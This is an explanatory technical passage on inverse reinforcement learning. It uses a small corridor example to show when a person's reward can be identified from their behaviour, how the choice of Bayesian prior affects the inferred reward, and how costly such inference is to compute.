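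If the reward can change from step to step, it can cancel this effect by subtracting 1 for ending the last step in D. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that, over a finite horizon, two rewards produce the same entropy-regularised behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping, ignoring states and actions that never occur. The potential may vary by step but must be zero after the last one.

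A time-homogeneous reward cannot include a term that applies only at the last step, so the person's behavior near the deadline can reveal the shaping. An added constant c remains undetectable because it corresponds to a potential of −c times the number of steps left, which is zero when the task ends without any last-step term.

### Rewards that stay the same throughout

We now assume a time-homogeneous reward r(s, a) and no terminal reward. On the last step, the formula for the reward becomes

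r(s, a) = (1/β) log π_H(a | s) + u(s)

where u(s) is the soft value with one step left. The last-step policy therefore gives all twelve rewards in the corridor except for four unknown numbers, u(A) to u(D).

The earlier steps supply these. In a deterministic task, the entropy-regularised probability of a path is exp(β × total reward) divided by exp(β V_1(s_1)). The total reward of a path is therefore V_1(s_1) plus the sum of (1/β) log π_t(a_t | s_t). We can also write that total using the last-step formula. Setting the two expressions equal gives

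u(s_1) + … + u(s_H) = V_1(s_1) + (1/β) Σ log [π_t(a_t | s_t) / π_H(a_t | s_t)]

The robot knows the sum on the right, and V_1(s_1) is the same for every path from B, so each path gives one linear equation in the four unknowns. The equation's coefficients are the number of times the person chooses an action in each cell. The last action does not matter, because its ratio is 1. The table shows four paths for a person with θ3 and β = 1.

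| Cells at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Visits to A, B, C, D | Sum of log ratios |
|---|---|---|
| B, B, B | 0, 3, 0, 0 | −0.945 |
| B, B, A | 1, 2, 0, 0 | −0.634 |
| B, B, C | 0, 2, 1, 0 | −0.257 |
| B, C, D | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.950 |

Subtracting the B, B, B row from the others gives u(A) = u(B) + 0.311, u(C) = u(B) + 0.688 and u(D) = u(B) + 1.207. The robot then adds the last-step log probabilities to get the rewards. Staying at D is worth 2 more than staying at B, and going left from B is worth 1 more than staying there. The robot has therefore recovered θ3 up to a constant, without a list of candidates.

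The method works because the four rows of visit counts have rank 4, meaning no row is a linear combination of the others. Each row adds up to 3, so raising V_1(B) by c raises every u by c/3, and the robot cannot detect this constant.

With H = 2, the possible rows are (0, 2, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which have rank 3. The person can reach D only on the final move and never chooses an action there, so the rewards for actions at D stay unknown. Two steps would be enough if the person sometimes started at C, because paths from B would let the robot compare u at A, B and C, and paths from C would let it compare u at B, C and D.

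Cao and colleagues prove a general version that also covers random transitions and a known terminal reward. It uses two conditions, full access and full action-rank. Full access means the person could be in any state when they make their last choice. Full action-rank means the table of visit counts, or expected visit counts if transitions are random, has as many independent rows as there are states. If a task meets both conditions, the policy determines a time-homogeneous reward up to a constant. If it has full access but not full action-rank, the reward is not identifiable. By a separate theorem, the reward cannot be identified from one starting state unless the person could reach every state in the same number of steps.

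### Which tasks pass the test

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already analysed deterministic tasks with no terminal reward. In these tasks, entropy-regularised behaviour always reveals the total reward of each trajectory, up to a constant for each starting state, so the remaining question is whether these totals determine the individual rewards. To test this, they tabulate how many times each trajectory visits each state-action pair. For the corridor, the table has 27 rows (trajectories) and 12 columns (state-action pairs), and it must have rank 12 to pass.

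Kim and colleagues prove that, in tasks where the person can get from any state-action pair to any other, the reward is identifiable at some long enough horizon exactly when the lengths of all possible round trips have no common factor greater than one. A single place to stand still is enough, because it allows a round trip of length one. They give the example of a neuroscientist who wants to use a mouse's movements in a maze to infer what it values, and recommend including a spot where the mouse can remain still.

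The corridor would fail this test if the person had to move to a neighbouring cell at every step. They would then alternate between the pair A and C and the pair B and D. Adding 1 to the reward for entering A or C and subtracting 1 for entering B or D would change the total of every three-step path from B by the same amount. The robot could not detect the change at any horizon.

Cao and colleagues also show that in a deterministic task, if the person can stay in the starting state and reach every other state within d moves, any horizon of at least d + 1 is enough. In the corridor, D is two moves from B, so H = 3 is enough, and no shorter horizon works. The general bound from Kim and colleagues would require seven steps.

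These conditions apply when the reward can be any function of state and action. Restricting its form can make identification easier. In the corridor, each candidate's reward depends only on the cell the person enters. H = 2 is then enough, because the last choice at B compares A, B and C, and the last choice at C compares B, C and D.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a general test for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The changes in the weights that leave behaviour the same do not depend on the true weights. A designer can therefore choose any weights, compute which combinations of features the demonstrations would fail to separate, and change the task before collecting demonstrations.

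### What the result depends on

The robot must know the policy exactly, at every step and in every state the person can reach. In the corridor calculation, suppose it estimates the chance of staying at B on the first step as 0.10 instead of 0.117 and scales up the other two probabilities to compensate. The estimated advantage of staying at D over staying at B then rises from 2 to 2.18. Cao and colleagues note that estimating the policy is more delicate with a finite horizon, because the robot needs many separate trajectories rather than one long recording. How many it needs is a separate question from whether the reward is identifiable.

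The robot also needs to know β and the right model of the person. Without β, it can recover the reward only up to scale. The visit-count test also works for a Boltzmann-rational person, who makes Boltzmann choices on optimal Q-values. The last-step policy again gives the rewards up to one number per state, and the equations for those numbers have the same coefficients. Only the known terms change, because a maximum replaces the log-sum-exp. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise find the same ambiguity for both kinds of person in discounted problems. But a robot that applies the entropy-regularised equations to a Boltzmann-rational person will use the wrong known terms and infer the wrong reward.

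The robot must also know the terminal reward. Suppose the person cares where they are when time runs out, but the robot does not know how much. A reward of 1 for entering D, a penalty of 1 for leaving it and a terminal reward of −1 for finishing there add up to zero on every path from B. The robot can therefore never tell whether the person's reward includes these three terms, however long the task. If it wrongly assumes that the terminal reward is zero, it will infer distorted rewards for ordinary steps.

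Finally, the person's actions must affect what happens. Kim and colleagues describe a task in which every action leads to a uniformly random next state. A person who strongly prefers one state has no reason to favour any action, so they choose at random, as they would with no preference. Every state is accessible, but every sequence of actions produces the same expected number of visits to each state, so the table has rank 1.

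### People who never make mistakes

The entropy-regularised person sometimes takes worse actions, and how often they do so shows how much worse those actions are. A person who always takes an optimal action gives the robot much less information about the reward.

For this case, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes the observed policy optimal. Any reward in the set has the form

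r_t(s, a) = V_t(s) − E[V_{t+1}(s′)] − (a penalty of any size, if the person never takes a in s at step t)

The values V_t are again free, except that they must be zero after the last step, and the penalties add further freedom. It matters whether the person ever takes an action, but not how often. A constant reward fits any policy, so finding one feasible reward is trivial, and *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) aims to recover the whole set of feasible rewards.

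In the corridor, suppose that B and C are worth 0, A is worth a and D is worth d, and that the person always goes right twice from B and then stays at D. They earn 2d. The best alternative is to go to A and stay there, which earns 3a. The behaviour is optimal if d ≥ 0 and a ≤ 2d/3, so the demonstrations show only that A is worth at most two thirds as much as D. Both θ2 and θ3 satisfy this. If the person instead followed the entropy-regularised policy, unlimited demonstrations would show that A is worth exactly half as much as D if the true reward is θ3, or nothing if it is θ2.

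Assuming a time-homogeneous reward shrinks the feasible set but can make it very sensitive to small errors in the estimated transition probabilities. Metelli and colleagues prove that, if the reward may differ at every step, a small error in these probabilities moves the set only slightly. They also give a two-step counterexample for time-homogeneous rewards. The expert takes one action on the first step and another on the second. The chance that the first action keeps the expert in the same state is just above one half in one version of the task and just below it in the other. However close these two probabilities are, the two feasible sets lie at least 1/4 apart, on a scale where rewards run from −1 to 1.

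### Watching the person in a second environment

The robot can also distinguish between rewards by changing the environment. Cao and colleagues consider two entropy-regularised people with the same reward but different transition probabilities or discount factors. If the two settings differ enough, the two people's policies together determine the reward up to a constant. The proof covers only discounted infinite-horizon problems.

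Changing the environment alters the future part of each Q-value but not the immediate reward, so the robot can separate the two. Comparing the two policies gives one equation for each state and action, and the unknowns are each person's value for each state. With four states and three actions, there are 12 equations in 8 unknowns. If the environments are very similar, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred reward.

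Cao and colleagues compare this with earlier work by Amin and Singh on demonstrators who make no mistakes. An observer who watches such a demonstrator in several suitably chosen environments can recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to a scale factor and an added constant.

A deadline provides some of this variation within a single environment. If the reward doesn't change over time, a person faces the same immediate rewards with three, two and one steps left, but the rewards still to come differ. Three steps in one corridor can therefore be enough, while an endless discounted task with an unrestricted state-action reward always leaves one number per state undetermined.

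### Tasks that can end early

Adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if every trajectory has the same length. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, states this condition.

Suppose the corridor task ends as soon as the person enters D, and the reward is θ2. Arriving on step 2 or step 3 is worth 1 either way. If we add 1 to the reward for every step, arriving on step 2 is worth 3 and arriving on step 3 is worth 4, so the person should delay. If we subtract 1 instead, the totals are −1 and −2, so the person should hurry.

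The constant now affects behaviour, so demonstrations carry information about it and the robot cannot set it arbitrarily. One solution is to keep the horizon fixed and add a "finished" state whose reward is known to be zero. The robot then infers the other rewards relative to it.

### Rewards that change only occasionally

In some tasks, the reward changes over time but not at every step. A person might explore for a while, get thirsty and look for water, then head home. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the reward sequence that changes the fewest times while still explaining an entropy-regularised policy.

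Shehab and colleagues' algorithm starts at the deadline and works backward. It finds the longest final interval that a single unchanging reward can explain, then starts a new interval before it and repeats. It checks each interval by solving a set of linear equations. It finds each boundary by bisection, repeatedly halving the range in which the boundary could lie, so the number of checks grows with the number of reward changes times the logarithm of the horizon. They prove that the result has the fewest possible changes and that the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

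The proof relies on the fact that the values after an interval do not affect whether a single reward can explain that interval. The published argument for this changes the reward at only one step of the interval, so the reward would no longer be constant. We can repair the argument with potential shaping. If the later values change by some function of the state, we can use that function as the potential and apply the same shaping at every step of the interval. The reward stays constant within the interval and the policy does not change, so the theorem holds.

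Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 5-by-5 grid with five actions, a horizon of 50 and a reward that changed at five random times. They scored the inferred intervals with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random guesses. The table shows averages over ten reward functions.

| Data | Adjusted Rand index | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 1.000 | 5.0 |
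| 8,000,000 trajectories | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 2,000,000 trajectories | 0.881 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 trajectories | 0.726 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 trajectories | 0.393 | 1.1 |

With less data, the algorithm allows a wider margin of error around the estimated policy, so fewer changes are enough to explain that policy. The algorithm therefore misses real changes but does not report extra ones. Still, a 25-cell grid required millions of demonstrations, far more than any person could provide.

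Shehab and colleagues also tried a second method, which assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of a few unknown features. They learned a reward from the exact policy in an open grid, then used it to predict behaviour in a grid with barriers. The predictions had a log-likelihood score of −1.252, where higher is better, compared with −1.250 for the true reward. A maximum-entropy method that knew the true features but assumed a time-homogeneous (unchanging) reward scored −1.324. That assumption makes it possible to identify the reward, but it can make the robot's predictions in a new environment less accurate when the person's wishes change over time.

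## Choosing the prior over rewards

Two robots that watch the same person and use the same model of how people choose can still disagree about the reward, because they started with different priors. More demonstrations remove some of these disagreements but not others. To see which, we divide Bayes' rule for one reward r by Bayes' rule for another reward r′:

p(r | D) / p(r′ | D) = [p(D | r) / p(D | r′)] × [p(r) / p(r′)]

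If r and r′ give every demonstration the same likelihood, the first bracket is always 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds no matter how much data the robot collects. If the likelihoods differ, each new demonstration multiplies the odds by another likelihood ratio, while the prior odds enter only once.

### What fades and what lasts

Suppose the designer of the corridor robot expects most people to like both ends, and gives θ1, θ2 and θ3 prior probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and goes left from B with three steps remaining. After this step, θ3 is the most probable reward, whereas with equal priors it was θ1. If the person starts again and keeps going left, each repetition multiplies the odds of θ1 against θ3 by 2.72, so this robot and one with equal priors eventually agree that θ1 is the most probable.

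| Times the person goes left | Posterior from equal priors | Posterior from 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 0.245, 0.033, 0.722 |
| 3 | 0.950, 0.002, 0.047 | 0.714, 0.002, 0.284 |
| 10 | over 0.999 for θ1 | over 0.999 for θ1 |

The robots would not agree if they only ever saw the person at B with one step remaining. θ1 and θ3 have identical Q-values there, so the second robot would still assign θ3 eight times the probability of θ1.

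The same thing happens when the robot considers a continuous range of rewards. Suppose it gives the reward of each of the four cells an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of the four rewards then has a standard deviation of 1/√4 = 0.5, and this stays the same after any number of demonstrations. When the task has a fixed length, adding a constant to every cell's reward doesn't change behaviour, so the likelihood depends only on the differences between cells. Under this prior, the average is independent of those differences, so the robot learns nothing about the average from them.

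As a result, the standard deviation of a single cell's reward starts at 1 and cannot fall below 0.5. The standard deviation of the difference between two cells' rewards has no such lower limit, so the difference is a better quantity to report.

Under other priors, the average can depend on the differences, but the robot still learns it only through the prior. Suppose unlimited demonstrations have shown that the four rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 2 plus an unknown constant c. With the N(0, 1) priors, c has mean −0.75 and standard deviation 0.5. If the prior for each cell is uniform between −2 and 2, every value of c between −2 and 0 is equally probable. The value of c makes no difference in the corridor, but it would in a task that can end early. A robot that took c to be −0.75 would conclude that the person dislikes being in B and C and wants to finish sooner.

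### Independent priors on each state

When the designer has no other information, Ramachandran and Amir recommend treating the states' rewards as independent, with the same prior for each. They justify this by the principle of maximum entropy and suggest several distributions for different kinds of task.

A uniform prior between −R_max and R_max suits a designer who knows only the range of the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggest an "improper" prior, which gives equal density to every real number, for a designer who doesn't want to choose a range. This prior cannot work in the corridor because adding any constant to the reward leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the total posterior probability is infinite and we cannot normalise it. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) rejects this prior for discounted problems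 for much the same reason.

Gaussian and Laplace priors suit tasks in which most states have negligible rewards, because both concentrate probability near zero. The Laplace prior has a sharper peak and heavier tails, so it fits better when a few states have rewards far from zero. Both priors also make very large rewards improbable, which offsets the higher likelihood these rewards tend to have when a demonstration is flawless.

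For tasks with a goal, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range, because most states should have low rewards and a few should have high ones. However, the distribution they give is symmetric. A reward is as likely to fall in the top tenth of the range as in the bottom tenth, at about 20% each, and on average half the states would have rewards above the midpoint. A designer who expects one goal among a hundred states needs an asymmetric Beta distribution.

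Assuming that the rewards of different states are independent is a strong assumption. In an adventure game, for example, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the player has the treasure, so states that then differ only in the door should have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir represent this with an Ising prior, which physicists use to model neighbouring magnets. In simulated games, it recovered rewards significantly better than uniform and Gaussian priors. The coupling parameter in their printed formula must be negative for neighbouring states to have similar rewards, because a positive value would favour opposite rewards.

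### Equal weight on what?

A uniform prior still involves an assumption about the reward, because it depends on how the designer describes the reward. Suppose again that B and C are worth 0, A is worth a and D is worth d, with a and d positive. With three steps remaining at B, moving right first is best if a is less than two thirds of d. The probability that this condition holds depends on which quantities the designer gives a uniform distribution.

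| Quantities with a uniform prior | Probability that right is the best first move |
|---|---|
| a and d, each between 0 and 1 | 0.33 |
| A's share of the total, a / (a + d), between 0 and 1 | 0.40 |
| log a and log d, each between log 0.01 and log 1 | 0.42 |

The first row also shows that giving every reward equal weight can give behaviours unequal weight. Before observing anyone, this robot assigns twice as much probability to a person wanting to go left as to wanting to go right.

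Lazzati and Metelli prove that, in some tasks, the uniform prior on rewards between −1 and 1 gives two policies different weights. They prove this for each of the three main models of the person (error-free, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised). They argue that a designer with no information should weight all policies equally, and they construct priors that do so. These priors are uniform over rewards for which the optimal values, and the losses from taking worse actions, stay within set limits. The results are for discounted infinite-horizon problems.

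This kind of neutrality can lead to poor predictions when the environment changes. For an entropy-regularised person, the average under the new prior of all the rewards that fit the observed policy is log π(a | s), up to rescaling. We obtained this reward earlier by setting v = 0, and it predicted poorly once a door closed in the corridor. With a deadline, the average is the same if the reward can change at every step, because the unknown values are equally likely to be positive or negative and cancel out. In simulations by Lazzati and Metelli, the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction in the new grid, but their method still tended to repeat the demonstrated actions.

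The new priors also depend on the environment. Lazzati and Metelli use them as a mathematical tool for choosing a policy, and note that policies may no longer have equal weight in a different environment. They don't treat the priors as beliefs about people, which would require believing that what someone wants depends on where the walls are.

### Features and smooth rewards

A separate prior on each state's reward is impractical in a large task. The usual alternative is to make the reward a weighted sum of known features and put the prior on the weights. The robot then infers one number per feature and can predict rewards in states it has never seen.

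A feature model excludes some rewards. If the corridor's only features are "the person enters A" and "the person enters D", then B and C are worth zero. This settles the unknown constant by assumption, but the robot can never discover that someone likes C, because a reward with zero prior probability has zero posterior probability whatever the person does. According to Arora and Doshi, accuracy depends on features that cover and distinguish everything the person cares about. They cite a proof by Neu and colleagues that accuracy also depends on how the features are scaled. For example, an N(0, 1) prior on the weight for distance means something different when the designer measures distance in metres than in kilometres.

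Levine, Koltun and Popović (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, allow the reward to be a nonlinear function of the features. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. A kernel gives the covariance between the values at two points:

k(x, x′) = b exp(−½ Σ λ_i (x_i − x′_i)²)

Here b sets the size of the rewards, and λ_i sets how quickly the reward changes with feature i. If λ_i is zero, feature i has no effect on the reward. In the corridor, with position as the only feature and b = λ = 1, the correlation between rewards is 0.61 for neighbouring cells and 0.01 for A and D. Evidence that someone likes C would therefore raise the robot's estimate of the reward at D.

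The method learns b and the λ values from the demonstrations. Ordinary regression fits a Gaussian process to observed outputs. Here the robot never observes the reward, so the fit can collapse to a solution in which distinct points have identical rewards. Levine and colleagues prevent this by adding noise to the feature values and a further prior on the kernel's parameters.

They tested the method on a simulated motorway where the driver should go fast but slow down near police cars. A weighted sum with one weight for speed and one for police cars cannot express this, because the police car changes the value of speed. Their method learned the rule from human demonstrations, but the two earlier methods they compared it with did not. Irrelevant features also harmed it less. Because the method returns a single reward function, the experiments are evidence for this prior but not for the accuracy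 of a full posterior. The method also assumes an infinite-horizon discounted task.

### Several goals or several people

The priors so far assume that one reward explains all the demonstrations. Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the observed actions into groups and explain each group by a simple subgoal, a reward for reaching one state. They use a Chinese restaurant process as the prior over groupings, so they don't have to fix the number of groups. The first action starts a group. Action i joins a group that already has c actions with probability c / (i − 1 + η), or starts a new group with probability η / (i − 1 + η). A larger η tends to produce more groups. With η = 1, three actions form one group with probability 1/3, two groups with probability 1/2 and three groups with probability 1/6.

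To save computation, Michini and How allow only states in which the demonstrator took an action to be subgoals. The algorithm can then solve the planning problem for every possible subgoal in advance. They report that this restriction did not reduce accuracy in their experiments, but it can rule out the person's goal when time is limited. If the corridor task lasts two steps and the person goes from B to C to D, they take actions only in B and C. The prior therefore gives D zero probability, although the person went there as directly as possible. Including the final state would fix this case, but not one in which time runs out before the person reaches the goal.

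The method also ignores the order of the actions because it uses Q-values from an infinite-horizon task. It would need a different likelihood for a finite-horizon task.

The same kind of prior can group whole demonstrations when several people with different wishes produced them. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) tested this on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured objects. With ten demonstrations from each of two simulated types of person, the method found two types and assigned every demonstration correctly, for an adjusted Rand index of 1.000. With three types, the index was 0.58 on this grid and 0.48 on a second one.

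This was partly because the first grid contained no blue objects. A person who liked blue and disliked red could only show that they avoided red. Their behaviour overlapped with that of another type, and no prior on the number of groups can separate people who behave alike.

The recovered rewards are less convincing than the groupings. After scaling all weight vectors to length 1, Katupilla and Lakshminath report an average error of 1.355 with two types, which is close to the distance of 1.41 between two unrelated (perpendicular) vectors. A maximum-entropy method that fitted one reward to everyone had a lower error of 1.194. Weights for colours missing from the grid cannot affect behaviour, so the robot can estimate them only from the prior.

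They also varied the concentration parameter, which plays the role of η. The true number of types was two, but after 300 rounds of sampling, values from 1 to 5 gave three and values of 7 and 10 gave four. With a value of 5, the method found the correct two after 500 rounds, so the earlier errors came at least partly from stopping the sampler too soon, and the test does not isolate the effect of the prior. Running the sampler on eight processors made it 4.8 times faster but reduced the score from 0.800 to 0.140, because the program often failed to match up the same group when it merged results from different processors.

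### Candidates from a generator

For many everyday tasks, nobody can list every possible reward in advance. A generator, such as a language model, can propose candidates that suit the situation, and the robot can then compare them using Bayes' rule. The robot needs to distinguish how often the generator proposes a reward from how probable that reward is before the demonstration.

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, separate the two explicitly. Their task is to guess which English word someone is spelling by stacking lettered blocks. A simple model of letter sequences proposes words that would complete the current stack. Each new word receives the weight

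prior × likelihood / probability of proposing it

The prior is based on how common the word is, and the likelihood comes from a model of how a person would plan to build it. Dividing by the proposal probability corrects for words that the generator produces often. For example, a stack reading "ink" may suggest "pink", but if the person puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes improbable because the move makes the word harder to spell.

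Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the method with guesses from 100 people in 16 scenarios. An exact calculation had to consider between 145 and 807 words. The method kept at most 50 at a time, and its guesses overlapped more with people's than the exact calculation's did.

| Method | Overlap with people's guesses | Probability given to the true word |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation over all words | 0.309 | 0.153 |
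| Proposals weighed by Bayes' rule, 10 samples | 0.342 | 0.183 |
| Proposals alone, 10 samples | 0.309 | 0.135 |
| People | 0.439 | 0.139 |

The approximation gave the true word more probability than the exact calculation did. The two should agree with unlimited samples, but with ten, words that the generator never proposes get no weight. The generator therefore still acts partly as a prior, and here that seems to have helped.

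In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model repeatedly proposes what someone controlling a robot arm might want to do next, and each goal's starting weight is proportional to the number of times the model proposes it. Suppose a generator proposed θ1 six times, θ2 once and θ3 three times in the corridor. After one step left from B with three steps remaining, the posterior would be 0.829, 0.019 and 0.152, which favours θ1 more strongly than equal priors do. The counts reflect what the language model tends to write, which may not match how often people want each thing.

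Fu and colleagues use the Good–Turing estimate of coverage, 1 − f/n, to decide how many proposals are enough, where n is the number of proposals and f is the number of goals that appear exactly once. They stop when the estimate reaches 0.95. Taken literally, this rule would stop after two identical proposals, with only one goal on the list. A missing goal does less harm in their system than it would with a fixed prior, because the language model keeps proposing new goals during the task. The robot also returns full control to the person if their movements point away from every goal on the list. Of the 12 participants in a study, 11 preferred this system to three alternatives, but the study did not test other ways of setting the starting weights.

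In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) use a vision-language model to write short programs that describe what the person was trying to do. A planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would have been if the program were correct. They argue that the search needs a prior because many programs can describe the same demonstration. Their scoring formula can optionally favor simpler programs, but it does not correct for how often the model proposes each one, and any program the model never writes has zero probability.

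The planner's scores made a large difference. In simulated tasks of moving objects to particular places, the robot succeeded in new scenes 59% of the time after three demonstrations, compared with 22% when the vision-language model evaluated its own proposals. On a real robot arm with four tasks, removing the scores lowered the success rate from 57% to 10%. The system therefore needed a likelihood as well as a good source of candidates. It keeps only the best program at the end, which discards uncertainty that a robot could use to ask questions.

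Other recent work uses language models differently. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes possible preferences and estimates how likely each action would be under them. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to write programs that predict a person's actions directly, then applies Bayes' rule to the programs, so it doesn't infer a reward. *GRACE* (2025) uses language models to write reward functions as code and improves them by evolutionary search.

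### The most probable reward or the average one

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that several methods that return a single reward have an implicit prior. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the reward with the highest posterior density. Choi and Kim replace the likelihood with exp(β f), where f is any score of how well a reward fits the demonstrations, and recover five earlier methods as MAP estimates.

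| Method | What the score measures | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories | How far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible total | Uniform |
| Maximum-margin planning, simplified | The same shortfall, sometimes squared | Gaussian |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | The feature on which the learned policy compares worst with the demonstrations | Uniform |
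| Policy matching | Squared difference between predicted and observed action frequencies | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy | Log probability of the trajectories | Uniform |

Ramachandran and Amir had already shown that another of Ng and Russell's algorithms, the one for a fully known optimal policy, is a MAP estimate with a Laplace prior. These results make the hidden preferences explicit, but most of the scores don't model how a person chooses. Only the maximum-entropy score is the logarithm of a probability of the data. For the other scores, exp(β f) is used as a likelihood but isn't a probability of the data.

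Choi and Kim also object to using the posterior mean, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their posterior probability. In their example, five states form a chain. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the first state. The true reward is 0.1 in the first state and 1 in the last, so the first action is best in every state, and the robot sees the person take it once in each. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the best policy for the posterior mean takes the second action in the first state, while the best policy for the MAP estimate matches the person's. Choi and Kim conclude that the mean is unreliable because it averages over reward functions inconsistent with the demonstrations.

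Those rewards are inconsistent only with a person who never errs. Under a Boltzmann likelihood, there is a real possibility that some of the five good actions were mistakes, so the mean still gives those rewards some weight. If the robot were certain that the person never errs, the problem would disappear, because the rewards that make a given policy optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, and any average of them satisfies the same inequalities.

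The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error in the reward. A policy that is optimal for the mean earns the most expected reward under the posterior, as Ramachandran and Amir prove for discounted problems, but this policy is not meant to reproduce the demonstration. The MAP estimate can change when the designer describes the same beliefs in terms of log rewards, and it may lie on a narrow peak that contains little of the total probability.

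Choi and Kim's experiments are less one-sided than their conclusion that MAP did consistently better. They used grids with an expert and rewards drawn from a known Gaussian distribution, and gave each method either that distribution or a uniform one as its prior. These are the results for a 24-by-24 grid with 36 regions:

| Estimate | Prior | Error in the reward weights | Value lost by the learned policy |
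|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Uniform | 3.27 | 1.38 |
| Mean | True Gaussian | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| MAP | Uniform | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| MAP | True Gaussian | 0.83 | 0.16 |

Choi and Kim compared MAP with the posterior mean in four settings. With the Gaussian prior, MAP had the smaller weight error in all four, and its policy lost less value. With the uniform prior, the mean had the smaller weight error in all four, but its policy lost less value in only one. They estimated the mean from random samples and found the sampler slow to converge, so inaccurate estimates may explain some of the cases where the mean did worse.

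Changing the prior affected the inferred reward more, and more consistently, than choosing between the posterior mean and MAP. With MAP, the correct prior cut the error in the reward weights by about four fifths but barely changed the quality of the policy. Many different weights lead to nearly the same behaviour, and which of them is inferred depends on the prior.

### Setting a prior in practice

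Most designers find it easier to judge behaviour than reward numbers, so they can check a prior by drawing rewards from it, computing the policy for each, and seeing whether the simulated people behave plausibly. With equal priors on the three corridor candidates and β = 1, a simulated person's first action from B is to go left 33% of the time, stay 19% and go right 47%. If real people almost never stand still at B, β is too low or the candidates are wrong.

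The width of the prior is also an assumption about how reliable the person is, which is easier to see in simulation than in the formula. Suppose someone at A has one step left and chooses between staying there and moving to B, with β = 1 and independent normal priors on the two rewards. On average, they choose the better cell only 53% of the time if each prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, 73% if it is 1, and 88% if it is 3. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, suggest a prior on how close to optimal the person's policy is, which they consider more natural to specify. They also use priors that link related tasks or people, so demonstrations of one task can inform the prior for the next.

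The designer should then repeat the inference with several reasonable priors. This table shows the results for a demonstration of one step to the left from B, taken with three steps remaining. The last two columns give the expected total reward of the robot's two best plans if it now takes over at B with three steps of its own.

| Prior | Posterior | Go to A and stay | Go to D and stay |
|---|---|---|---|
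| Equal | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 2.73 | 1.16 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.447, 0.060, 0.493 | 2.82 | 2.09 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.245, 0.033, 0.722 | 2.90 | 2.95 |

Under all three priors, the person probably likes A, since θ2 has a posterior probability of at most 0.09. The most probable reward changes from θ1 to θ3 between the first and second rows, but the best plan does not change until the prior probability of θ3 reaches about 0.79. A designer who reports only the most probable reward would miss this. If the person started again from B and went left a second time, going to A would be the better plan under all three priors.

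## How hard the inference is

Repeating the inference with several priors is easy in a task as small as the corridor. Inference in larger tasks is harder for three reasons. The robot has to plan for every candidate reward, because the likelihood depends on Q-values. It has to search or sum over the candidates, and there may be billions of them. It also needs enough demonstrations to tell the candidates apart, and faster computers do not reduce the number it needs.

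### Planning for one reward

Let S and A now stand for the numbers of states and actions. Backward induction computes a Q-value for every state, action and step. Each Q-value requires an average over up to S next states, so the whole computation takes about H × S² × A operations. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that is 800,000 operations. Repeating this for a million candidate rewards takes 8 × 10¹¹ operations, or about 13 minutes at a billion operations per second. If the transitions are deterministic, each action leads to only one next state, and the million candidates take 8 seconds.

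One planning run gives the Q-values for every state and step, so the robot can score more demonstrations under the same reward with little extra computation. Each new reward requires another planning run. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stresses this computational burden for Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which sample from the posterior by a random walk and must recompute the Q-values for each reward they evaluate. Measured running times therefore depend heavily on the sampler.

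Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finite-horizon planning is P-complete. A computer can solve P-complete problems in time polynomial in the size of the input, but of all the problems it can solve that way, these are the least likely to get much faster when many processors share the work. Deterministic tasks are an exception. We can tabulate the highest total reward for getting from each state to each other state in one step, combine two copies of the table to cover two steps, then four, and so on, which covers 1,024 steps in ten rounds. This shortcut fails with random transitions, because the best plan for the second half depends on where chance has taken the person. The robot can still plan for different candidate rewards in parallel.

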